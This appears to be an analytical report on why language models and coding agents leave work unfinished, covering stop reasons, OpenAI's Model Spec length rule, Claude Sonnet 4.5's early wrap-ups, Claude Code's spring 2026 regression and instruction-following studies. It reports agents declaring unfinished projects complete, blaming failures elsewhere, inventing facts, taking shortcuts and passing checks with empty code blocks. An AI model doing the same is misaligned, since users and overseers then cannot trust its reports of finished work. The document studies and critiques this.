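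Two pages of Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows* and *Task budgets*, include four stop reasons. These would mean different things to a user who asked for a file of five functions and received three.

| Stop reason | What ended the response | What it means for the two missing functions |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model ended its turn | The model left them out |
| `tool_use` | The model paused to use a tool | They may still come in a later step |
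| `max_tokens` | The response reached the output cap | Hard truncation |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The conversation filled the context window | Hard truncation |

Anthropic made the last of these standard with its Claude 4.5 models. Suppose a developer sends 190,000 tokens to a model with a 200,000-token window and allows 16,000 tokens of output. An older Claude model rejects the request because the total exceeds the window. A Claude 4.5 model accepts it and stops after 10,000 tokens if it hasn't finished. The newer behaviour is better for short answers, which would fit in the remaining space, but it lets the model start some long answers that it cannot finish.

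Many of Anthropic's current models can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, about 31 times GPT-4 Turbo's cap, so an ordinary source file fits easily. But developers can set a lower cap, and the model's thinking counts towards it. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, a model that thinks for 3,500 tokens has fewer than 600 left for the file. Anthropic recommends a cap of at least 64,000 tokens at the `xhigh` and `max` levels of reasoning effort.

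The code `end_turn` rules out hard truncation but doesn't show why the model stopped. A length penalty, a lack of ability or a wrong estimate of how many tokens remained would each produce the same code.

### OpenAI's rule on long answers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* contains a rule titled "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi listed it among the default behaviours in the first version of the spec.

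In its Model Spec, OpenAI gives reasons for both long and short answers. It wants models to be thorough and to take on laborious tasks without complaint. It also wants them to produce something the user can use immediately, such as a program that runs, rather than a partial version that needs more work. But hard limits can interrupt a long answer, and redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. OpenAI concludes that models should generally do what the user asks, even if it takes a long response.

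In one example, a user asks for a list of every week between November 27, 2023, and May 4, 2024. OpenAI marks a response as a violation if it gives only the number of weeks and suggests a date calculator for the rest. The full list has 23 lines, so a length limit would be a poor reason to refuse. The dates fall in the period when users were complaining about GPT-4 Turbo, though OpenAI does not connect the example to those complaints.

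Another example involves a real limit. A developer has set the output cap to 1,024 tokens, and a user asks the model to rename all the variables in a longer Python file, from names like `fileName` to names like `file_name`. In the answer OpenAI approves, the model explains the limit, returns the first part of the file up to the end of a function, and offers to continue when the user writes "continue". OpenAI marks three other answers as violations:

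- The model starts the file and runs out of tokens in the middle of a line.
- The model refuses because the output would be too long.
- The model shows the general pattern and abbreviates some portions for the user to fill in.

OpenAI does not argue for each verdict separately, but the verdicts follow from its reasons. If the model works in parts, the user eventually gets every line, and the first part ends at a sensible place. A file that breaks off mid-line contains a broken function. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, although the model could do the job in parts.

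The abridged answer makes its gaps clear but leaves the tedious part of the work to the user. It's also especially unhelpful for this task because if the user fills the gaps with the original code, the old variable names return and the program may no longer run.

Delivering a file in parts also makes work for the user, who would have to join at least three responses to get a 3,000-token file. In an automated system there may be nobody to write "continue", so the developer would have to build that step into the software, as Gauthier did in aider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

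A model can follow the rule only if it knows its cap and can judge how much it has already written. OpenAI says it will inform the model when a developer sets a non-default cap, but doesn't promise to do so for the default cap. Models also have difficulty judging length, as Zhang and colleagues found when they asked for word counts.

Other parts of the document could weaken the rule's effect on elision. OpenAI classes the rule as a guideline, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. A developer who tells the model to be brief might therefore get an abridged file without asking for one. The rule also tells models not to repeat substantial parts of the user's request. OpenAI's example is repeating installation instructions that the model has already given. But a complete edited file consists mostly of code the user pasted in, so a model that learned this advice too broadly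 might write "rest of code unchanged". OpenAI has published no results showing whether this happens.

These examples come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 18, 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and changed guidance on teenagers and false premises. The notes mention a few other small changes without listing them, and do not mention the length rule.

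The rule is much better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's post about how it writes and uses the document, describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models meet that target. They wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models.

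Guo and Wolfe do not give a separate score for the length rule, and one would mean little, because they averaged fewer than three conversations per point. Their tests used simple everyday requests and did not cover agents, so a model could score high overall and still often leave gaps in long files.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished early

An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and reading the results. Each step adds text to the context window, so a long job can fill the window even if every response is short.

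Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a running count of the tokens left in its context window. Anthropic says the API adds the window's size, 200,000 tokens, to the instructions at the start of every request. After each tool call it adds an update, for example that the conversation has used 35,000 tokens and 165,000 remain. Anthropic calls this context awareness and says it lets the model manage a long task without having to estimate how many tokens remain.

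*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by the software company Cognition, describes adapting its coding agent, Devin, to the new model. Cognition found that as the context window filled, the model summarised its progress and moved more quickly to wrap up tasks. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete because it estimated that the window was nearly full when plenty of room remained.

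Cognition called this "context anxiety". The name describes a pattern of behaviour and is not evidence that the model had a feeling. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

The number of tokens left seemed to affect how the model worked as well as when it stopped. Near the end of the window, it wrote more notes for itself and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. It ran many tools at once early in a session but was more cautious about doing so near the limit. Running tools in parallel also filled the window faster, so the early finishes came sooner.

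A model's output depends on everything in its context, including the count of remaining tokens. Wrapping up near a real limit helps, because a clear summary is more useful than a function that breaks off halfway. It becomes a problem when the model underestimates how many tokens remain. Suppose an agent has used 120,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and needs another 50,000 to finish. If it correctly estimates that 80,000 remain, it continues, but if it estimates 40,000, it wraps up and leaves unfinished a job that would have fit.

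A model that stops early because it estimates that few tokens remain is not doing so to save effort, since it would continue if its estimate were higher. A goal of saving effort would give it a reason to stop early however many tokens remained.

Training may have made the model cautious. If Anthropic scored attempts that ran out of tokens as failures, as Yu and colleagues did by default, it would have been safer for the model to underestimate how many tokens it had left. Cognition suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to be aware of how many tokens its tool calls would produce. Both ideas are inferences, because Anthropic has not published how it trained the model to use the count.

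The wrong estimates are surprising because the API tells the model exactly how many tokens remain after every tool call. The model might misjudge how much it has written since the last update, but the next update should correct that error. Neither company has explained why the underestimates persisted, and Cognition has not published examples.

### What the companies tried

Cognition first told the model not to wrap up early. An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough, so the company repeated it at the end.

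Changing the stated window size worked better. Sonnet 4.5 had a test version with a one-million-token window, which Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes as available only to certain customers. Cognition turned on the larger window but never let the agent use more than 200,000 tokens of it. The model then behaved normally. In the example above, an agent that had used 120,000 tokens would now have 880,000 left in the stated window. Even if it estimated half that, it would still expect to have far more than the 50,000 it needed.

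This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the agent could still use only 200,000 tokens while the window the model had been told about grew fivefold. The result also counts against the alternative explanation that models get worse as their context fills up. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, but that decline should be about the same at 200,000 tokens with either window.

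But Cognition did not report how often the model stopped early before or after the change, and it did not describe a controlled comparison. It had also rebuilt much of Devin around the model. The effect is probably real, since it was large enough for engineers to notice in daily use, but its size is unknown.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own coding agents. Its engineering post on building complete applications describes two ways to free up room in a long session. The first is compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation so that the same agent can continue. With compaction alone, Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up early. The engineers therefore used context resets, clearing the context window and starting a new agent with a written handoff that described the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem but added delay, token use and complexity.

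Sonnet 4.5 may also have benefited less from compaction because it was worse than later models at choosing what to remember. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, the model scored 43% on BrowseComp, a test of searching for information, regardless of how much compaction it was allowed. Anthropic mentions this result while explaining that later models became better at choosing what to remember. If a summary leaves out something important, an agent can fail to finish even when it has plenty of room left and estimates that room correctly.

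The quality of a model's notes also matters when its context is reset. When Cognition relied on the notes Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself, performance fell. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, so the next stage could omit something the user had requested.

Agents can also finish too soon without misjudging how much context they have left. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic post, describes agents that attempted too much at once, ran out of context partway through and left broken code with no documentation. Later agents, with no memory of the previous session, saw that some work existed and wrongly declared the whole project finished. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* dates the original post to November 2025 and describes Anthropic's remedy, in which one agent sets up the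 project and another makes incremental progress in each session.

Context editing, which clears items such as old tool results from the context window, helps when a model is actually running out of space. In a 100-turn web-search test, Anthropic found that it let agents complete work that would otherwise have failed because the context ran out, and that it reduced token use by 84%. Anthropic did not report how many tasks failed without it.

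Anthropic's engineers reported that switching to a newer model, Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the early finishes "on its own", so they dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. This looks like an improvement from training, but the switch may also have removed the automatic token count. Anthropic's list of models that receive the count includes Sonnet 4.5 and leaves out Opus 4.5. Testing Opus 4.5 with and without a count would separate the two explanations.

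Opus 4.5 did not always deliver a working product, even without context anxiety. When an engineer asked it to build a video-game maker without help from other agents, the game's characters appeared on screen but did not respond to input.

### Stated budgets in the models of 2026

Anthropic no longer gives the automatic count to many of its newer models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus models from 4.7 onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 still receive it, but their context windows hold one million tokens, so the count stays high for much longer. Anthropic doesn't explain why it stopped providing the count, or connect the change to Sonnet 4.5's early finishes.

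Developers can instead give the newer models a task budget, a token budget that covers all the thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final answer that follow one user message. The model sees a countdown and uses it to decide what to do first and when to finish. Unlike the budgets in Kimi's training, a task budget does not change the model's weights, and a developer can raise or remove it at any time.

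Task budgets are also only advisory. A later version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* says that Claude may exceed its budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Only `max_tokens` cuts off the output, and it applies to each request, while a task budget can span many requests.

A token budget that is too small can produce the behaviour that users call lazy. In the June 2026 version, Anthropic warned that Claude may refuse the task, cut its scope aggressively or stop early with a partial result when the budget is clearly insufficient. Its example was a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the API accepts, for a coding task that would take several hours. Anthropic advised developers who saw unexpected refusals or early stops to raise the budget before changing anything else.

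To choose a budget, developers should first measure how many tokens typical tasks use without one. Anthropic suggests starting at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 out of 100 tasks stay within. A budget set at the average would be too small for many ordinary tasks, and the longest tasks would be the most likely to be left incomplete.

The countdown can be too low if a developer's software subtracts the tokens already used and also resends the full conversation history, because the server subtracts that history too. Suppose an agent has used 45,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget. If the software reports that 55,000 remain, the server can subtract the 45,000 again, and the countdown shows only 10,000. Anthropic warned that this mistake makes Claude wrap up earlier than the budget allows. The result resembles Sonnet 4.5's early finishes, but here the error is in the number supplied to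 the model.

A similar problem can occur when a user asks for the rest of an unfinished job. According to Anthropic, a message such as "Continue." starts a new budget, but the countdown still includes earlier history that is still in the context. If the first attempt used most of its budget, the second may appear to have little room from the start. A user who gets another partial answer could blame the model.

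These warnings are good evidence that stated budgets can cause unfinished work, since Anthropic can observe its own models and has little to gain from publicizing a fault. But the documentation doesn't include figures for how often this happens or how often Claude tells the user what it has left out. A researcher could run a simple controlled test by giving one model the same task with several stated budgets, all large enough for the whole task, and counting the missing parts. If omissions increased as the stated budget fell, the stated budget alone would be the cause, because the model would have had enough room every time.

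## Claude Code in spring 2026: shorter output to save time and tokens

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case of product settings making a model's work worse. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become careless and quick to stop. In its April 23 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made to save time or tokens.

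| Change | In effect | Models | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Long waits and heavy token use |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a fault that repeated the deletion every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7's long output |

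Anthropic said that developers who called the models directly through the API saw no change. The weights stayed the same throughout, and the company undid each change with a software release. Length pressure can therefore harm a model's work without any retraining.

### Less reasoning by default

Anthropic had set the default effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then found that the model thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort, which also let subscribers do more before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box inside the program.

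Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the reasoning setting easier to see, but most users kept the default of medium. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and raised the default back to high, and to a new level called `xhigh` for Opus 4.7.

A small average loss can hide a large loss for some users. Suppose that medium effort does not affect the success rate on the 90% of tasks that are routine, but lowers it by 20 percentage points on the 10% that are hard. The average falls by only two points, but an engineer who works only on hard tasks sees a 20-point drop. Anthropic did not publish its results by difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation for the gap between its tests and users' experience.

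### The caching fault

The second change concerned sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic temporarily stores the processed text of a conversation in a cache to save computation. After a long break, the cached copy is gone and the system has to process the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which a single message after the break could use up a significant share of a subscriber's limit.

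To save tokens, Anthropic meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a programming error, the system deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. As the model worked, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless and increased token use, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits unexpectedly fast.

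Many people probably ran into the fault. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he did more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

This fault removed part of the model's input rather than favouring shorter output, so it was not length pressure. It could still lead to unfinished work if a deleted plan included steps the model had not yet taken. Anthropic reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but did not mention missing parts in the model's work.

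### The 25-word limit

In the third change, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that Claude Code gives the model. The line was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail, an exception that did not apply to text between tool calls.

In Claude Code, the model edits files through tool calls, so neither limit applied to the code itself. Coding quality still fell, possibly because a model uses the text between tool calls to state a plan or check a result, and 25 words leave little room for either. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ similarly argued that instructions against narrating a decision also remove the narration that would expose a mistake. The user also claimed that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. InfoQ reports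 that the user's workaround improved the output but gives no measurements.

Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, it ran broader evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of coding tasks, and a company tests the old and new prompts on separate sets of 500 tasks. Even if the prompts are equally good, the results will differ by at least three percentage points about 30% of the time. Testing both prompts on the same tasks reduces this noise but does not remove it.

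The same problem makes the 3% figure uncertain. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or publish its size or margin of error, and it reported the one result out of several that showed a drop. The results for two models agree, so chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic also said the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have a different effect in another product.

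The evaluation measured coding quality, and Anthropic did not count placeholders or missing functions, so a lower score could come from complete code with more errors. The result is good evidence that a brevity instruction can make a model's work worse, but weak evidence that it causes the model to leave code out.

Anthropic also used model training to reduce verbosity, along with prompting and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. It did not describe the training or report a test of its effects, and nothing it published shows that the training did harm. Any such harm would have remained after April 20, because deleting a line from the prompt does not undo training, and it would also have reached API customers.

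Outside measurements from these weeks conflict. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, put the fall in code quality at 47%, based on his team's tracking of defects, security problems and completed tasks. It also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, a difference too small to show a decline. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an essay on the complaints, notes that Claude Code still performed normally on a daily public benchmark in early April, when the caching fault was active.

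### Session logs from an AMD engineer's report

In early April, a user posted a long analysis on GitHub of Claude Code's behaviour. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the user as Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a review by an independent developer, attributes the data analysis to Ben Vanik. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Vanik, writing as benvanik (2026), drew on 6,852 session files that Claude Code had saved on his computer between January 30 and April 1, containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude itself produced the analysis and wrote the report.

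From March 12, the saved files no longer contained the model's reasoning, so Vanik estimated its length from the signature, a string of characters that remains in each block of reasoning when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month, and was about 600 after March 12.

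The way the model worked changed as well.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also wrote a script that searched the model's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the model keep working if it found one. The script did this 173 times after March 8 and never before. The earlier zero may mean only that the script did not exist yet, because Vanik added each phrase in response to something the model had done and does not say whether he searched the older logs for the same phrases.

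Few of the matches directly concern unfinished work. In Vanik's breakdown, which adds up to 149 instead of 173, the largest group is 73 messages in which the model blamed a failure on something other than its own changes. In another 40, the model asked for permission to continue. In only 22 did it propose stopping early or moving the work to a new session.

The timing fits Anthropic's three changes poorly, because most of the measured decline in files read per edit came before any of them. The number fell from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. It was 2.5 in the week Anthropic cut the default effort, and fell gradually to 1.6 by the end of March. The logs end two weeks before the 25-word limit, so they contain no evidence of its effect. InfoQ, however, wrote that the reported symptoms "align closely" with the three causes.

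Other things changed during the same period. The logs begin before the release of Opus 4.6, so part of the baseline comes from an older model. Judging by the percentages in the table, there were only about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the last. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in March. Some of the new projects may have needed less reading, and he could not supervise each session as closely.

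The share of changes in which the model rewrote a whole file instead of editing part of it rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. A full rewrite usually takes many more tokens than a small edit, so this increase is evidence against a simple drive to save output.

Vanik treats the word "simplest" as a sign that the model was choosing whatever took the least effort. The word's use rose from 2.7 to 4.7 times per 1,000 tool calls. But *Thinking Depth Regression* notes that Claude Code's system prompt included language such as "Return the simplest working solution", so the model may have been repeating its instructions. That would explain the rise only if Anthropic added or strengthened the wording during those weeks. The report also quotes the model calling its own work "lazy and wrong" after Vanik had corrected it. Models readily agree with criticism, so the phrase is poor evidence of a motive.

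### Anthropic's reply to the log analysis

Cherny replied on GitHub and copied his reply to the discussion site Hacker News under the name bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw, not how much the model thought. He attributed the shorter reasoning to two other changes. The first was adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each turn how long to reason. Anthropic had introduced it with the launch of Opus 4.6 on February 9. The second was the cut to medium effort, which he dated to March 3, a day earlier than the post-mortem does.

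The February change fits the logs better than the March one. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports Laurenzo's reply that the team had been running at maximum effort for some time, so medium effort is an especially poor explanation for what they experienced.

Later in the discussion, Cherny examined five sessions from another user, all at high effort. On the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, it had done no reasoning. The turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user wrote that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the sessions soon reported similar poor results even without adaptive thinking.

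The post-mortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes. *Thinking Depth Regression*, an independent review, suggests that the caching fault may have looked like missing reasoning, or that closer investigation did not support Anthropic's first idea. The caching fault began on March 26, so it cannot explain a decline in February. The cause of that decline remains unknown.

### How cost and speed enter product decisions

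Developers pay the same rate for reasoning as for code, and the reasoning is often much longer. *Claude Code Models* (2026), citing Anthropic's price list for June, puts the price of a million output tokens at $5 for Haiku 4.5 and $50 for Fable 5. Opus 5, released in July, costs $25 according to claudefa.st, a site about Claude Code. In April, The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5.

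At $25 per million tokens, a 3,000-token file costs 7.5 cents, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it cost 50 cents. A company that wants to save money would therefore cut the reasoning first, as a lower effort setting does.

According to claudefa.st, Opus 5 has a fast mode priced at $50 per million output tokens, so customers pay twice as much to get the same tokens sooner. Shorter reasoning reduces both the wait and the cost, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which of the two a company wanted to reduce. Cherny named both when he called medium effort a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve". He also explained that users had complained about how many tokens Claude consumed per task, Fortune (2026) reported.

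Flat-rate subscriptions strengthen the incentive to shorten output, as they did with ChatGPT in 2023. Vanik paid $400 for his use of Claude in March, which he estimated would have cost $42,121 at API prices. *The Claude Code Nerf* concludes that no subscription can cover the cost of full reasoning for heavy users, and that companies will quietly reduce it.

The estimate overstates the gap. Vanik assumed $75 per million output tokens and $15 per million input tokens, three times the rates for Opus 5. At the lower rates, the same use would come to about $14,000. API prices also include a profit margin, so they are higher than what Anthropic spends. The essay wrongly gives the ratio between the two sums as 122, when $42,121 is about 105 times $400. In Vanik's report, 122 is the growth in estimated cost from February to March.

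Less reasoning does not always save money. Vanik compares a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens and gets the answer right with one that reasons for 200 tokens and needs ten attempts. Both generate 2,000 tokens of reasoning, but the second also has to process the conversation ten times. He argues that deep reasoning would have cost Anthropic less for users like him. His logs are not enough to confirm this, because he expanded his use of Claude in the same month that its costs rose.

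By late 2026, users could control the trade-off more directly by choosing among up to five effort levels on Anthropic's models, from low to max. Anthropic explains in its guide to choosing an effort level that higher levels take longer and use up a subscriber's limit faster, and that low and medium suit routine tasks. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* warns that the model is less capable on harder tasks at low and medium effort. According to claudefa.st, Claude Code's default in July was `xhigh` for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model that had the setting.

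The effort setting affects the length of the reasoning and, according to claudefa.st, how many files the model opens and how long it works before checking in with the user. Kiro, another coding tool, advertises "faster, shorter responses" at lower levels and reserves thorough code generation for higher ones. A low setting can therefore lead a model to stop work early. A user can check for this by repeating the task at a higher level with the same model and prompt.

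The length of visible text still depends partly on instructions that users do not see. After the post-mortem, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might trade intelligence for something else.

### Claims of secret throttling

Some users made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic secretly reduced the model's reasoning when its servers were busy. In the Hacker News discussion after bcherny's reply, the user who had analyzed the logs claimed that for a month, subscribers had been getting about a tenth as much reasoning as before, and that the amount varied with server load. He said this happened even at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off.

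His data by time of day do not support this well. After March 8, the estimated median length of reasoning was 589 characters during US working hours and 485 outside them, the opposite of what he had expected. Vanik points instead to the spread between individual hours. The highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest before March 8 and 8.8 times afterwards. But the highest value in the later period comes from only 13 blocks of reasoning at one in the morning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

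Anthropic has repeatedly denied the accusation. In September 2025 it said that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026 it told reporters that the change in default effort had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power or with its new model Mythos (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). VentureBeat described the throttling claims as unproven.

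Anthropic acknowledged the shortage, telling Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", and that computing power was a constraint across the industry. It also limited use openly. TechDefused reported that Anthropic had changed session limits and caching to manage demand, and that it expected about 7% of users to reach their limits more often. Lower usage limits make people wait or pay more, but they do not make the model reason less on accepted requests.

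Anthropic repeats in its post-mortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights, but when the company cut the default effort, it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in its product in return for speed, and it told users about the change. Secret throttling would go further. One way to look for it would be to run the same prompts through a subscription and through the API with identical settings. Vanik's analysis does not include this comparison.

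## Omissions far below any output limit

Many incomplete answers are only a few hundred words long, well under half the output limit. Being cut off at the limit cannot explain why they are incomplete, but training that favors short answers might.

### Three prompts with room to spare

Ma and Liu used three prompts that each called for a long or multi-part answer. One task was to explain topics in quantum mechanics, including superposition, the double-slit experiment and Bell inequalities. Another was to list at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and the last was to write a 1,000-word essay.

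In the default condition, they set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable next token. In the "detailed" condition, they added an instruction to be as exhaustive and lengthy as possible and raised the temperature to about 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens more random. They scored the default answers' coverage from 0 to 1, mainly by checking for expected keywords.

| Model and prompt | Default words | "Detailed" words | Coverage of default answer | Missing from default answer |
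|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum topics | 313 | 552 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o, eight challenges | 299 | 269 | 0.90 | 3 of 8 items |
| GPT-4o, 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | 0.40 | 67% of the length |
| DeepSeek reasoner, quantum topics | 152 | 414 | 0.30 | Bell inequalities and other content |
| DeepSeek reasoner, 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 0.20 | 87% of the length |

Ma and Liu do not give the output limit. But GPT-4o wrote 988 words in the detailed condition, so the limit did not stop the default essay at 326 words unless it differed between conditions.

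GPT-4o's default answers were all about 300 words long, although the prompts asked for very different things. This uniformity and the longer answers in the detailed condition suggest that the model learned a default length. Several kinds of length pressure in training could produce one. Ma and Liu suggest that raters may have rewarded brevity to save reading time. They had no information about how either model was trained, so the role of length pressure is unknown.

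The longer answers may also have been incomplete. Ma and Liu report how many words the models added under the exhaustive instruction, but not how many of the missing topics those words covered. For example, GPT-4o's 552-word answer could still have left out Bell inequalities.

A default length explains the list of challenges less well. GPT-4o wrote about 60 words on each of its five items, so eight items would have taken about 480 words. A default of 300 words could explain why it stopped at five, but then the instruction to be exhaustive should have produced a longer list. Ma and Liu argue that the model's bias towards brevity was strong enough to override the instruction. This is hard to test, because both a longer answer and an unchanged one would count as evidence of the bias.

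The omissions may have had another cause. Lack of ability is unlikely, since He and colleagues got 100 correct functions in one answer from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Forgetting the request is also unlikely. In a separate test, Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o 12 facts, then sent it 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text in every turn, and it still recalled all 12 correctly after 140 turns. GPT-4o may have learned from human writing that lists tend to have about five items, or the result may be chance.

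These results could well be due to chance, because Ma and Liu used only three prompts and do not say how many times they ran each one. Running each prompt many times at both temperatures, with and without the instruction, would show how much effect the instruction itself had. The keyword score is also unreliable, since a list with only five of the eight items scored 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words when they asked for 1,024, so it does not always write as little as the 326 words in the other study. The wording of the prompts or the version of the model may explain the difference. Both studies used models that are now old.

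### Many instructions at once

A model may also miss parts of a request because it cannot reliably satisfy many requirements in one answer. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 paper by Harada and colleagues, *Curse of Instructions*, in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions only about 15% of the time. This can happen even if the model usually follows each instruction. If it followed each one 83% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all ten in about 15% of its answers.

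*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same decline in ten models, with up to ten instructions for text and up to six for code. A simple statistical model that used only the number of instructions predicted performance with an error of about 10%, even for combinations of instructions that were not used to fit it.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Vasileva gave 15 models one to 12 constraints at a time and checked the answers with fixed rules instead of a language model. One prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight characters, and three required words.

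When given eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had a less than 50% chance of meeting every constraint once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models dropped below 50% with three or fewer.

Only some of these failures are omissions. The constraint most like a request to include a part required particular words, and models met it 80% of the time overall, but they produced the right number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. Vasileva found that as she added constraints, compliance fell most for those a model must keep track of throughout an answer. Her results therefore explain a wrong format or count better than a missing function.

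Some answers met a constraint in form only. When a prompt required code blocks, 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty ones. The essays may not have called for any code, but the result shows that a stub can easily pass an automatic check.

Researchers disagree about why extra instructions do harm. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so small risks add up. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the harm to interference between instructions. It reports that, excluding logically impossible pairs, about 12% of pairs failed far more often than the success rates for the single instructions would predict. Its stated margin of error, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not include that estimate. Even at 12%, most pairs showed no such interference, so the two findings are closer than they appear.

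Vasileva also asked models to check and revise their answers. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.7's success rate, but raised GPT-5.5's by 3.7 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 11.5. Planning the answer first did not help. This pattern is what we would expect if the models lacked the ability, since a model that had merely learned to stop early should improve more when asked to complete the work. Harada and colleagues, however, roughly doubled the success rate of the older GPT-4o by having it check and correct its answers.

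The output limit affected results even though the requested texts were short, because models that reason at length could use up their tokens on hidden reasoning before finishing the answer. The limit can therefore cut off an answer that looks far too short to have reached it. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second. DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved with a higher limit, with its success rate falling below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

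Vasileva varied length pressure directly, but only for some models and only while they were in use. Her experiment therefore cannot show whether length penalties during training made any of the models worse at following many instructions.

### Coding agents that stopped early

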